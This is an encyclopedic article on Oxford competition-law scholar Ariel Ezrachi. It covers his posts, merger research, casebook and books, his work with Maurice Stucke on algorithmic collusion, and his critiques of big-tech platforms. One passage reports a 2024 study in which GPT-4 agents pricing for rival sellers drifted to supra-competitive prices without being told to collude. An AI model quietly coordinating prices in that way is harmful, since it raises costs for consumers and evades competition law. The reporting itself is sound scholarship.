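# Ariel Ezrachi: Oxford competition law professor and scholar of digital markets

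## His posts at Oxford and his work before digital markets

Ariel Ezrachi is a legal scholar at the University of Oxford who works on competition law, known in the US as antitrust. He is a Fellow of Pembroke College and directs the university's Centre for Competition Law and Policy. Outside the field, he is known mainly for his work with the American scholar Maurice Stucke. They were among the first to argue that pricing algorithms could keep prices high without any agreement between sellers. He has since written books about digital platforms and advised several public bodies. Before all this, he spent more than a decade on older problems, chiefly mergers, cartels and supermarkets.

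### What competition law does

The oldest target of competition law is the cartel, in which rivals agree to fix prices or share markets. This is explicit collusion, and it is illegal. Tacit collusion is harder to deal with because rivals keep prices high by watching and responding to each other, without any agreement. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may each learn that the other will match any price cut by the evening, so neither cuts. This is generally lawful, since a court can hardly order a firm to ignore what its rivals charge. In a 1993 case about wood pulp producers, the European Court of Justice held that parallel pricing proves collusion only if collusion is the only plausible explanation for it.

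The law also places special limits on any single firm with enough market power to be considered dominant. A dominant firm may undercut its rivals, for example, but it may not sell at a loss to drive them out. Under merger control, firms that plan a large merger must notify an authority, which can clear the deal, block it or attach conditions. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, sets rules in advance for the largest digital platforms, known as gatekeepers. The European Commission can enforce those rules without first proving that a particular practice harmed competition.

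### Education and first posts

The fullest account of Ezrachi's education is his own footnote in *Merger Control and Cross Border Transactions* (2005), a working paper for the Oxford centre. He lists a DPhil (the university's doctorate), a Master of Studies and an MA, all from Oxford. He also lists an LLB, a first degree in law, and a "BB", but does not say where or when he took either. The faculty's page about him, the University of Oxford's *Ariel Ezrachi*, lists no degrees.

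The same footnote gives his position in 2005 as Slaughter and May University Lecturer in Competition Law and Fellow of Pembroke. He had also published articles on international merger control in American law journals in 2002 and 2004. Oxford's biography doesn't say when he became director of the centre, but he was involved in its teaching by 2009 at the latest: *Oxford Law News* (2010) carried a photograph of him among the judges who had attended that year's training programme. The university also gave him a teaching award for 2008-9.

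### The two professorships

Ezrachi has held two professorial positions at Oxford, supported by different donors. In its *Development Programme*, the university lists the Slaughter and May Professor of Competition Law among the posts it names after benefactors in return for major support. It notes that Slaughter and May, a London law firm, also supports law at Pembroke, but it does not publish the sum. Ezrachi's title changed from Slaughter and May lecturer to Slaughter and May professor after 2005 and by June 2017, when the new title appeared on the slides of Ezrachi (2017), *Virtual Competition*. This was probably the same job under a higher title, since Oxford sometimes grants the title of professor to its associate professors.

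A law firm's competition practice earns its fees from companies that deal with competition authorities, so a gift from such a firm raises a question about the professor's independence. According to the University of Oxford's *Our benefactors*, university panels fill such posts through open competition, with no representative of the donor present. The holder is a university employee, and the donor may not influence the holder's research. These are the university's own assurances, and they cannot settle whether a gift tied to one subject leads a faculty to favour that subject. There is little sign that Ezrachi writes to please corporate clients, and one of his later books is titled *How Big Tech Barons Smash Innovation and How to Strike Back*.

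The other position is a new chair, which Oxford credited to a donation from the Law Foundation, a charitable trust that promotes the study of the theory and practice of law, in its advertisement *Professorship of Competition Law* (deadline 10 January 2024). Oxford wanted someone to lead teaching and research in the subject at every level, supervise doctoral students and mentor junior colleagues. The post carries a Professorial Fellowship at Pembroke and a seat on the college's Governing Body, whose members act as trustees. Oxford announced in *Ariel Ezrachi appointed Professor of Competition Law* that he would take up the chair on 1 September 2024. Ezrachi responded that competition law helps to keep the economy dynamic, protect consumers and "safeguard pluralism".

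The announcement left out the law firm's name, but the old title has remained in use. The International Bar Association's *Speaker details* for a conference in Florence in September 2025 still called him the Slaughter and May Professor. His faculty biography does too, and it cannot simply be an old text, because it describes in the past tense a research project that he led "from 2020 to 2024". The firm's name may have moved with him to the new chair, but Oxford's notices do not settle this.

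Oxford may have advertised Ezrachi's earlier job in December 2024, when it sought an *Associate Professor of Competition Law* to start the following September. The post came with a tutorial fellowship at Pembroke, which involved teaching the college's undergraduates contract, land law or trusts. That resembles Ezrachi's previous role, since the Portobello Bookshop's page for his book *Competition and Antitrust Law* describes him as "Fellow and Tutor in Law" at the college. Oxford did not call the advertised post a replacement. If it was one, the Law Foundation's money paid for an additional position in competition law, not just a more senior title for the existing one.

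### The centre and the journal

The Oxford Centre for Competition Law and Policy brings together the university's teaching and research on the subject. Its courses cover British, EU and American law and the economics behind them. It also runs guest lectures, training for competition officials and an annual symposium on enforcement. Ezrachi led a project there on competition policy and economic inequality, funded by the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity.

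The centre has trained national judges in European competition law. National courts in the EU have had wide powers to apply that law themselves since 2004, and many judges had seldom dealt with it before. In early 2009, according to *Oxford Law News*, the centre held its third programme for judges, a five-day course on how national courts enforce the law and work with the European Commission. The Commission subsidised the course and then paid for more training in 2010.

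The *Journal of Antitrust Enforcement* grew out of a partnership with George Washington University. Ezrachi edited it with William Kovacic, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities. The antitrust scholar Joshua Wright reprinted their call for papers in *Announcing The Journal of Antitrust Enforcement* (2012) and described the venture as "a fantastic idea". The editors asked for articles of 8,000 to 15,000 words and promised peer review. Oxford University Press published the first issue in April 2013, and the Texas A&M University Libraries catalogue entry, *Journal of antitrust enforcement*, lists two issues a year.

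Ezrachi and Kovacic asked how authorities apply competition rules, while most law journals in the field concentrate on what the rules mean. Their questions included how to design an agency, how to measure its performance, and how well leniency (sparing a cartel member that confesses) works. The University of Oxford's *The Journal of Antitrust Enforcement* (2013) describes the journal's scope more broadly, adding the goals and values of competition law and its bearing on sustainability, equality and democracy. Ezrachi later wrote about the law's goals himself.

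### Mergers that cross borders

Ezrachi's early research dealt with mergers reviewed by many countries. His 2002 article examined General Electric's attempt to buy Honeywell, which the American authorities had cleared and the European Commission had blocked in 2001. In the 2005 working paper he asked why governments had not agreed on common rules, even though the lack of them was costly. Exxon's merger with Mobil had reportedly been subject to review in about forty jurisdictions. Each authority has its own forms, fees and timetable, and in practice the burden depends on the most demanding authority.

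Ezrachi attributed the failure to a trade-off in merger control between how binding an agreement is and how many states join it. Each additional state, he argued, brings interests that negotiators must accommodate, so an agreement that nearly every state can sign tends to impose only weak obligations. He considered detailed obligations realistic only among a few states with similar interests.

He also set out why a government might prefer not to join a binding code. It may want to protect a national champion or local jobs, and the code would take away its freedom to do so. A large jurisdiction that can already block foreign mergers affecting its own market gains little by making concessions. When local firms profit at the expense of consumers abroad, their home government also has a reason not to intervene.

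From this Ezrachi concluded that neither a world merger agency nor a global code was viable. He could also point to the failure of broader efforts on competition law, from the Havana Charter of the 1940s to talks at the World Trade Organization. That left binding agreements between pairs or small groups of states, and voluntary guidelines for everyone else. For the guidelines he looked to the International Competition Network, a forum of competition agencies founded in 2001, which he later served as a non-governmental adviser. Agencies could discuss good practice there as professionals, without their governments giving up any sovereignty.

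EU members gave a single authority control over their largest mergers, but this is reasonably consistent with the argument because they already shared a market and a court. The effect of voluntary guidelines is more doubtful. Ezrachi credited the network with a consensus that a binding approach would arguably not have produced. But because states can endorse a recommendation and then apply only the parts that suit them, as he conceded, their agreement is weak evidence of a change in practice.

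A companion paper, *Under (and Over) Prescribing of Behavioural Remedies* (Ezrachi, 2005), examines the policy considerations that make authorities more or less willing to attach behavioural remedies to mergers. A behavioural remedy is a promise about future conduct that someone then has to monitor, whereas a structural remedy changes the shape of the firm, typically through the sale of a business.

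### The casebook and the edited volumes

Students are more likely to know Ezrachi from his casebook. The library catalogue EconBiz lists it in 2008 as *EC Competition Law: An Analytical Guide to the Leading Cases*. "EC" later became "EU" in the title, and the eighth edition came out in 2024. According to Hart Publishing's (2019) description of the sixth edition, each chapter opens with the relevant laws and guidelines, then summarises the cases one by one with analysis and commentary. The book covers agreements between firms (Article 101 of the EU treaty), abuse of dominance (Article 102), the Merger Regulation, enforcement, intellectual property and state aid.

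A guide to the cases is close to a guide to the law itself, because Article 102 forbids the "abuse" of a dominant position and gives a few examples but doesn't define abuse. Lawyers have to learn what the word covers from decades of judgments.

Alongside the casebook, Ezrachi edited a series of collections, several of them on subjects that the centre had also covered at its events. *Article 82 EC* (2009) dealt with abuse of dominance and used the article's old number. It appeared while European lawyers were arguing over whether to condemn a dominant firm's practice, such as a loyalty rebate, for its form or only after examining its effects. *Criminalising Cartels* (2011) followed a 2009 conference on the spread of criminal penalties, where speakers discussed the forces behind the trend and its effects on the people involved. The argument for prison is that a company can treat a fine as a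 cost of doing business, but a manager who fixed prices can't dismiss a prison sentence in the same way. The arguments against it are the heavier burden of proof and doubt about whether juries see price-fixing as a crime. The *Research Handbook on International Competition Law* (2012) returned to the problem of many authorities overseeing one market. It included a chapter by Daniel Sokol and William Blumenthal on how merger rules differ between countries, which the website Australian Competition Law lists among its readings.

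Of his books from this period, *Private Labels, Brands and Competition Policy* (2009) is the closest to his later interests. It concerns the products that supermarkets sell under their own names. A supermarket with its own brand of coffee is both a customer and a competitor of the big coffee makers. It decides which jars go at eye level and what each one costs, and it may hear about a supplier's promotion before shoppers do. Consumers benefit from lower prices, but the retailer could use its control of the shelf to weaken the brands that compete with its own. An online marketplace that sells its own goods beside those of independent merchants is in much the same position.

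Ezrachi kept working on retail for years. In a 2012 article he looked for a European standard on buying alliances, in which retailers purchase together. These alliances can get lower prices from suppliers, but they can also become cartels of buyers. The centre held its twelfth symposium on retail competition in 2016. By then the subjects of the events and news that the University of Oxford lists for the centre had begun to change. The university listed a report on the retail symposium that October and an item titled "How do you throw the book at an algorithm?" in December.

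## The work with Maurice Stucke on pricing algorithms

By December 2016, Ezrachi had spent at least twenty months writing about pricing algorithms with Maurice Stucke, a law professor at the University of Tennessee. Stucke had been a prosecutor at the US Department of Justice and later advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, according to Columbia Business School's *Maurice Stucke*. The two were writing together by September 2014, when *Curious Case of Competition and Quality* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2014) discussed how authorities treat the quality of products as well as their price. Stucke visited Oxford in 2015 and 2017. His posts there include a fellowship at Ezrachi's centre and a senior associateship at Pembroke, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking.

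Ezrachi and Stucke (2015) turned to algorithms in *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*. The paper was in circulation a week after the Department of Justice announced, on 6 April 2015, its first criminal case against price fixing in an online marketplace. The law professor Salil Mehra had already posted an article about "robo-sellers" that March, and the book chapter *Autonomization and Antitrust* credits Mehra, Ezrachi and Stucke with the first groundbreaking publications on the subject.

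Ezrachi and Stucke started from the legal idea of an agreement. To prove collusion, an authority normally has to show that people acting for rival companies reached a common understanding. But if each company has handed its pricing to software, those people may never have spoken, or even thought about each other much. Ezrachi and Stucke remembered when shop clerks stamped prices on tins and a new price took weeks or months to reach the shelf, whereas software can change a price within milliseconds. It can also go badly wrong, as when pricing software on Amazon raised the price of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, to $23,698,655.93.

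### The four scenarios

The 2015 paper set out four ways software might be involved in collusion. Ezrachi and Stucke gave each one a chapter in their book *Virtual Competition* (2016) and returned to all four in the journal version of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (2017).

In the Messenger scenario, executives at rival firms agree on prices and use software to apply them and to detect and punish cheating. In the April 2015 case, for example, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, had agreed prices with competitors and used algorithms to keep to them. Britain's competition authority found in 2016 that two sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other's posters and frames on Amazon's UK site, again with the help of software. The law easily covers such cases because the agreement itself is illegal, whether or not the software worked.

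Competitors can also negotiate through computers, as an older example shows. In the early 1990s, US airlines published their fares through a shared computer system and could attach a first and last ticket date to each fare. The Department of Justice alleged that the airlines used these dates to bargain. One airline would post a higher fare starting some weeks later, and the others would respond with their own fares and dates until all had committed to the increase. Travel agents had little use for the dates, and a settlement stopped the airlines from posting most of them.

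Hub and Spoke also keeps its name throughout. In this scenario, rivals rely on the same outside provider, which might collect their cost data and then suggest or set the most profitable price. Each firm plainly has an agreement with the provider, but an authority has to find out whether the firms also have one with each other. If the provider designed the software to help its customers collude, Ezrachi and Stucke would treat the arrangement as an ordinary cartel. Otherwise, an American court would apply the more forgiving "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against any benefits, and evidence of what the firms intended could decide the case. Their example was Uber, whose algorithm sets fares for drivers who might otherwise compete. In 2016 a federal judge in New York let a claim along these lines go ahead, finding it plausible that drivers had signed up on the understanding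 that other drivers would accept the same algorithm.

Ezrachi and Stucke (2024), in *The Role of Secondary Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment*, argue that having several competing providers would not necessarily solve the problem. In their view, prices can also align when rivals use different hubs, and this could do the same damage as price fixing, but on a far wider scale.

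The book covers the Predictable Agent scenario in a chapter titled "Tacit Collusion on Steroids". Each firm chooses its own software, with no shared provider, and its staff program it to follow a rival's price rise and to respond at once to a price cut. They expect the staff of other firms to do the same. Ezrachi and Stucke compare this to blackjack, where a player facing opponents with card-counting computers would want one too. A cartel charge would probably fail, because the firms have made no agreement and tacit collusion is generally lawful.

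Ezrachi and Stucke saw two other routes in the FTC's power over unfair practices and, in Europe, the rules on dominance. Neither looks easy. The FTC had lost two cases about practices that help rivals coordinate, *Boise Cascade* in 1980 and *Ethyl* in 1984. Under the *Ethyl* ruling, it would need evidence that the firms had at least tacitly agreed to the practice, had an anticompetitive purpose, or had no legitimate reason for it. The last would be hard to show, because firms will usually have a legitimate reason to automate their pricing.

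Careless emails can show a firm's purpose in using an algorithm. In 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the trading firm Athena of manipulating closing share prices with an algorithm that its staff had named Gravy. In their messages, staff described the practice as "owning the game". The firm paid a $1 million penalty without admitting guilt. Ezrachi and Stucke expected other companies to write more guarded emails in response.

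Ezrachi and Stucke first described the fourth scenario in 2015 as the Autonomous Machine. It is the only scenario whose main name changed, becoming "Artificial Intelligence, God View, and the Digital Eye" in the book and the Digital Eye in the 2017 article. People give the software a goal, such as the highest possible profit, and it learns by trial and error how to reach it. They may even have programmed it not to fix prices. If it settles on high prices anyway, its owners have neither agreed to them nor intended them, and Ezrachi and Stucke's table lists liability as "unclear". In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Harrington concluded that such collusion does not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American ban on cartels, and proposed a way to make it unlawful.

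Ezrachi and Stucke had no simple remedy for the Predictable Agent or the Digital Eye. Hiding prices from sellers would often mean hiding them from shoppers, who need them to find a bargain. An authority could order firms to make their software ignore data useful only to competitors, but the software might infer the missing facts from other data. A smaller firm could program its software to pursue market share, but its rivals' software might learn to respond with steep discounts in that firm's home market.

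### Why the speed of matching matters

An invented example shows how software that quickly matches a rival's price cuts could keep prices up without any agreement. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs them 6 a unit. At a price of 10, each sells 50 units a day and earns 200. If one cuts its price to 9, it sells all 100 units and earns 300. Once the other matches the cut, they share the customers again and each earns 150.

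If the rival takes a day to respond, the seller that cut its price gains 100 in that time. It then earns 50 a day less than it did before the cut, so the gain is gone after two more days. The cut may still be worth it if some of the new customers stay loyal or the rival is slow to notice. But if the rival's software responds in 15 minutes, the seller gains only about 1 and loses it within half an hour, so it has little reason to cut its price.

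Fast matching also reduces the loss from raising a price first. Suppose both sellers charge 9 and one goes up to 10, hoping the other will follow. It sells nothing until the other does. If that takes a day, it loses 150 and needs three days at the higher price to recover the money. If it takes 15 minutes, it loses about 1.60 and recovers it in 45 minutes. Ezrachi and Stucke made the same point about announcements. Companies used to publish price rises weeks ahead to see how competitors would react, and with software they can see the reaction in seconds.

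The sums in the example work out this way only because the products are identical, customers see every price at once and no third seller can come in at 8. Ezrachi and Stucke (2017) also limited their claim in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a note for the OECD. They expected tacit collusion by algorithm in markets with few sellers, similar products, visible prices, frequent small sales and high barriers to entry, but not in "every (or even most) markets". A common rule of thumb is that tacit collusion is frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. But Ezrachi and Stucke thought that algorithms might extend it to markets with five or six.

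### The objection

Several economists thought this was unlikely. Fast matching explains why a high price might last, but not how the sellers arrive at it. In the example, it would sustain a price of 8 or 9 just as well as a price of 10. The sellers have to settle on the same price without being told which, and this gets harder when there are more of them or their costs differ. Ulrich Schwalbe, Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis argued that firms could rarely solve this problem without communicating. In laboratory experiments, even a brief chance to talk made it much easier for people to agree on a high price and stick to it.

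If this is right, the gap in the law is smaller than Ezrachi and Stucke feared. Pricing software could not keep prices high without some form of communication between firms, and an authority can prosecute the firms for that.

Ashwin Ittoo, a computer scientist, and the lawyer Nicolas Petit raised a more technical difficulty in 2017. A learning program needs a reasonably stable environment, but a rival that is also learning keeps changing its behaviour. They thought obstacles like this made collusion a less immediate danger, but they didn't rule it out. Ittoo knew the argument well, as he had commented on the technical side of neural networks for the OECD note.

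### The reply of 2020

In *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, Ezrachi and Stucke (2020) answered the economists mainly with case law. They pointed out that American and European courts have accepted for decades that rivals can keep prices up without communicating. Their strongest example was the American judge Richard Posner, who had written in 1969 that this was improbable. In 2015 he ruled in favour of phone companies accused of fixing the price of text messages, accepting that each might have raised its price independently. In *CISAC*, the EU's General Court overturned a European Commission decision against copyright collecting societies because the Commission had not shown that independent decisions were an implausible explanation for the societies' conduct.

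Ezrachi and Stucke added that if high parallel prices were impossible without communication, as the economists held, a court could infer communication from the prices alone. Firms would then have to prove that they had never talked to each other, which they could hardly do.

The cases are good evidence of what judges believe but much weaker evidence of how markets work, since a court may find no proof of an agreement that did exist. Posner also relied on the familiar point that a seller can hardly ignore its rivals when it sets a price, which would be true even if tacit collusion were very rare.

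Ezrachi and Stucke made a stronger case when they criticised the experiments. People in a laboratory play for a few hours, while companies may watch each other for years and learn what to expect. They also noticed the odd implication that if petrol stations keep prices high through secret conversations, they have no reason to hand pricing to software that can't take part. This is a clever point, but stations may buy the software for other reasons, such as saving staff time.

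Ezrachi and Stucke also had some evidence of what vendors were offering firms. One vendor, Boomerang, advertised that its software could end price wars "before they even begin". This suggests that Boomerang expected customers to want a Predictable Agent, though it doesn't prove that the software works.

### Simulations, petrol stations and language models

The best-known test of the Digital Eye is a set of simulations that Emilio Calvano and three other economists published in 2020. Each simulated seller used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program scores every price it could charge and updates the scores as profits come in. The programs started with no information about the market and could not send each other messages. With two sellers, profits typically ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. This gain fell to 64 per cent with three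 sellers and 56 per cent with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both prices then rose back over the next few rounds.

This largely refutes the claim that programs can't coordinate without communicating. It is weaker evidence about real shops, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change every 15 minutes, 500,000 rounds would take about 14 years. A firm could train its software in a simulation first, but it would have to guess how its competitors behave. Even so, the economist Timo Klein considers it a misunderstanding to believe that autonomous collusion is still science fiction.

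German petrol stations provided evidence from an actual market. In 2017 the Danish company a2i Systems began offering them its pricing software, according to Oxera's *The risks of using algorithms in business* (2020). Stephanie Assad and three other economists then studied what happened to margins. They had no list of the stations that had bought such software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station changed its prices. In their 2020 working paper, margins rose by about 9 per cent at stations that appeared to have adopted the software, but only at those with a competitor nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it and rose by 28 per cent if both did.

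That pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped stations predict demand, since a station without competitors should have benefited too. The increase also took about a year to appear, which would fit programs slowly learning. The scenario is less clear. If the two stations used different software, it was a Predictable Agent or a Digital Eye, but if both were customers of the same company, it may have been closer to Hub and Spoke.

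Language models need far less practice. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put copies of GPT-4 in charge of two competing sellers and told them to seek long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. Within 300 rounds they were charging well above the competitive price. Prices were much lower when the researchers changed the prompt slightly to mention that undercutting a rival brings in more sales. These models are now several generations old, but the result still matters for the law. It makes the Predictable Agent harder to separate from the Digital Eye, because someone wrote the instructions and a court could ask what that person expected to happen.

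Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices.

### The cases

The prominent American cases of 2025 concern Hub and Spoke. The Department of Justice had sued RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, and accused it of basing its recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords. In a November 2025 settlement, the company agreed to stop using such data to calculate rents and to train its models only on data at least a year old.

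Las Vegas hotels did better in court when guests sued several of them for using pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. By the time the case reached a federal appeals court, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other. In August 2025 the court held that the software licences did not by themselves restrain competition. The hotels had remained free to ignore the software's recommendations. So sharing a provider is not enough to break antitrust law, as Ezrachi and Stucke had said ten years earlier. A plaintiff probably also needs evidence such as pooled confidential data or a sign that the firms were relying on each other to take part.

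The debate over the Predictable Agent and the Digital Eye is still mostly among lawyers. In *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, Fisher (2026), senior counsel at the American Antitrust Institute, wants courts to revive the idea of a tacit agreement because he thinks the evidence now shows that pricing algorithms help firms to coordinate. Sethi (2026) goes further in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, arguing that existing American law already covers tacit collusion by algorithm, since the reasons for tolerating it in people do not apply to software. Sethi's argument is more convincing for the Predictable Agent than for the Digital Eye. A court can't easily tell a seller what price to charge. It could order a firm to delete an instruction to punish discounts, but a Digital Eye may not contain one.

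## His arguments about platforms, innovation and the purpose of competition law

The dispute over pricing algorithms is partly about how far competition law can stretch. By 2016, when *Virtual Competition* came out, Ezrachi held the general view that it stretches further than most practitioners admit.

### Competition law as a sponge

Ezrachi writes in *Sponge* that officials from leading authorities fly abroad to praise the "purity" of competition law and warn their hosts not to mix it with social or political aims. He considers this purity an illusion. Legislatures created competition law for political reasons, and each country has since shaped it to suit its own history and economy. The law therefore absorbs outside values like a sponge.

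Ezrachi compares economics to a membrane that limits how much the sponge absorbs. If an authority has to show that a merger would raise prices, it can't easily block the deal just because a minister dislikes the buyer. The limit is imperfect because economists disagree about what some of their basic terms mean, and experts who start from the same principles often reach opposite conclusions in court. Ezrachi also describes "bypasses", in which a state avoids the analysis altogether by exempting an industry or letting a minister overrule the authority.

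Germany's economics ministry used one in 2002 to allow a merger between the energy company E.ON and the gas supplier Ruhrgas, which the country's competition authority had prohibited. The ministry reasoned that the merger would protect the national gas supply and make E.ON more competitive abroad.

This case is weaker evidence than it seems that social aims enter competition analysis, because the authority had applied the usual analysis and said no, and the ministry had to overrule it. Ezrachi answers that a bypass limits what the law can do, so the outcome is much the same. A better example of a social aim entering the analysis, which he mentions only in a footnote, is a European Commission decision published in 1993. It exempted a joint venture between Ford and Volkswagen in Portugal from the ban on restrictive agreements. The Commission took into account the roughly 5,000 jobs that the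 factory would bring to one of the poorest regions in the Community, though it said that jobs alone would not have been enough.

Richard Posner, the judge whose change of mind on tacit collusion Ezrachi and Stucke later cited in their favour, took the opposing view on the purpose of antitrust law. He wrote in 2001 that almost everyone in the field agreed that its only goal was economic welfare. Hewitt Pate, then the top antitrust official at the US Department of Justice, said in 2005 that enforcers should stay narrowly focused on efficiency and consumer choice.

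Ezrachi agrees that economics should guide the analysis, but he thinks the consensus is partly just a shared use of words. People who favour "consumer welfare" disagree about whether it includes firms' gains as well as buyers'. Posner and Pate could accept this and still want enforcers to keep other aims out as far as possible. Ezrachi doesn't really argue against that, since he says he is describing how competition law absorbs other aims, like a sponge, and not promoting it.

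Ezrachi warns that a flexible law is a good target for lobbyists, and that the most effective lobbying may be hard to see. Authorities often resist a company that openly asks them to drop a case. But if the company pays for think tanks, conferences and academic papers, it can change what officials regard as sound economics, and they may then apply its view believing they are neutral. Ezrachi, whose own title publicly includes a law firm's name, is especially critical of academics who hide their funding.

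### When competition does harm

In *Competition Overdose* (2020), Stucke and Ezrachi criticized the overuse of the idea of competition. "We do not challenge the benefits of competition as such," Ezrachi said in a webinar reported on by ProMarket (2021), a website of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. *The Race to the Bottom*, an essay drawn from the book, describes an almost religious belief in competition shared by both American parties, whose politicians disagree about almost everything else.

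One of the book's main examples is college sport. American universities spend heavily on facilities and coaches to attract the best football and basketball players. Many of their athletics programmes lose money, but a university that cuts back alone risks losing players to the others. One college closed its football team but reversed the decision after hate mail, threats and a faculty vote of no confidence in its president. The universities could agree to limit coaches' pay, but this would probably break antitrust law. Stucke and Ezrachi suggest exemptions that would let competitors make such agreements to stop a race to the bottom.

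*Competition overdose* (Albæk, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022), a symposium in the journal *Concurrences*, was mostly favourable to the book. But Svend Albæk, an economist at the European Commission, thought that "Regulation Underdose" might have been a better title. He argued that few of the problems in the book would improve if there were fewer competitors. Some firms cheat or exploit their customers, but he doubted that monopolists would treat them any better. He was also wary of an exemption for college sport. Universities had long used common rules to hold down what athletes received, and in 2021 the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling against some of those rules.

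Two other contributors, Jorge Padilla and Salvatore Piccolo, built a model to define harmful competition more precisely. Two firms choose how much to produce, and each manager can also spend money to stop some of the rival's output from reaching the market. As this sabotage gets cheaper, both firms sell less and the price rises. When sabotage costs almost nothing, the market collapses. Padilla and Piccolo concluded that authorities should pay more attention to how firms compete and less to how large they are.

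In their reply, Ezrachi and Stucke accepted that regulation and competition are hard to separate. But they pointed out that politicians who call for more competition rarely ask for stronger rules too, and often promise that competition will make rules unnecessary. They also imagined a town with one gourmet supermarket and one discounter. A second discount chain buys the gourmet shop and turns it into a discounter. The town's two shops now compete harder, but people who liked the better food can no longer buy it there.

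Ezrachi and Stucke thought it would be hard to blame regulation for this, but in their example planning rules limit the space for a new gourmet shop, so regulation is part of the problem. Their pandemic example is stronger. American states bid against each other for protective equipment, and New York paid nearly 15 times the normal price for masks. A single federal buyer could have avoided this, so the example passes Albæk's test of whether fewer competitors would have been better.

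### The inequality project

Ezrachi and Stucke left it to governments to provide what competition cannot. In his Leverhulme project, Ezrachi examined whether competition law could itself help poorer people. The University of Oxford's *The Effect of Competition Policy on Economic Inequality* (2020) announced the grant to Ezrachi, Christopher Decker and the doctoral student Amit Zac. The idea is that if weak enforcement lets firms charge too much, money moves from customers to shareholders, who are usually richer. The debate had been mostly abstract, and the team wanted to test this link with data.

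Papers listed under the University of Oxford's project *The Effect of Competition Policy on Economic Inequality* include a 2022 study of enforcement and household inequality in Britain and a 2024 paper on competition policy and the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers. Another is about whether the law's effects on inequality are, in the words of its title, "an incidental by-product or a path for societal change", a question close to the one behind *Sponge*. Oxford's notices about the project include no overall conclusion on whether stronger enforcement reduces inequality.

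The team's 2025 paper on dark patterns, website designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, has a clearer result. In an online experiment, people of all kinds were susceptible, and there was little sign that income, education or age made much difference. This suggests that rules against dark patterns should protect everyone, but also that such rules are a less obvious way to reduce inequality.

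### Who decides which innovations survive

*How Big-Tech Barons Smash Innovation* (2022) grew out of a change of mind. In an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Ezrachi and Stucke recalled that they had trusted the market to deliver innovation, even while they worried about algorithmic collusion. They became less optimistic during research that the European Commission asked them to do in late 2017.

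Ezrachi and Stucke argue that Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have too much control over who can operate in their ecosystems to be compared to coral reefs. Many people see these companies as engines of innovation, and Ezrachi notes in the University of Oxford's *How Big-Tech Barons Smash Innovation*, an interview about the book, that the reef comparison is common. An ecosystem's owner welcomes inventions that make its own services more valuable, but it has a reason to buy, copy or kill those that might replace them. It also sets the fees and controls the flow of data, so it can discourage an inventor long before a product reaches the public.

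Ezrachi and Stucke do not consider all innovation good. A new way to track or manipulate users may leave them worse off, however ingenious it is. In *Toxic Innovation in the Digital Economy* (2022), they argue that the leading companies design their ecosystems to extract value, often at the expense of individuals and business users.

Stucke and Ezrachi (2025), in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, compare Google's strategy for Android, its mobile operating system, to a Venus flytrap, which lures insects with sweet sap and then snaps shut. In their account, which draws on the US government's case against Google, the company first attracted phone makers and developers with an open system. Once Android ran on about three-quarters of the world's mobile devices, Google closed it. Phone makers that wanted its app store had to use Google's version of Android and preinstall its search engine and browser,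 so even a better search engine could struggle to reach users. App developers paid a commission of 15 to 30 per cent.

Nicolas Petit, who had questioned the argument about algorithms, took nearly the opposite view of big tech in a 2020 book. He argued that these companies face more competition than their market shares suggest, because each has to keep innovating to stop the others from displacing it. Ezrachi and Stucke concede that the companies invest heavily in research, but object to the kind of innovation that results and to the loss of the kind that never appears. Their complaint is hard to test because nobody can count the products that investors declined to fund.

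Stucke and Ezrachi offer some indirect evidence. Half of listed American companies disappear within about ten and a half years, yet the big five have lasted much longer. Entrenched power could explain this, but so could being good at innovating. They also mention that Meta's shares rose by more than 20 per cent shortly after a hostile Senate hearing in early 2024, and conclude that investors saw no threat to its dominance. But Meta had just reported strong results and announced its first dividend.

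In a post for Oxford's law blog, Ezrachi and Stucke ask policymakers to consider the value of an innovation, the incentives behind it and the diversity of the innovators. In the LSE Business Review, they recommend backing cities and "tech pirates" (disruptive outsiders) rather than the big ecosystems. The advice on diversity is the most practical, since an authority can block a takeover or stop a platform from shutting out a newcomer. Judging value is much harder, because an official would have to predict whether an invention will help people before it has been widely used, and the companies with most to lose would try to influence that judgment.

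### Generative AI

In their article on AI supply chains, Stucke and Ezrachi ask whether generative AI will disrupt these ecosystems or strengthen them. They describe the industry as layers, from chips and cloud computing to the large "foundation" models and the applications that developers build on them. They imagine a competitive market in which each layer has several rivals and no firm operates in more than one layer.

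In reality, Nvidia had an estimated 80 per cent of the market for the specialised chips as of 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about two-thirds of the cloud infrastructure market in 2021. A model developer that couldn't get enough computing power might accept money from one of these three and then spend it on the same company's cloud, which gives the investor a customer and perhaps some influence over a possible rival. Microsoft had reportedly invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023, and both Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic.

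Stucke and Ezrachi fear that companies that build applications could face the flytrap again. These companies send their users' requests to someone else's model, and the data may help improve it. The model's answers also become more tailored to those users, which makes it harder to switch. "Open" models are only a partial solution, because some developers withhold important parts. Meta, for example, did not share the training data for Llama 2.

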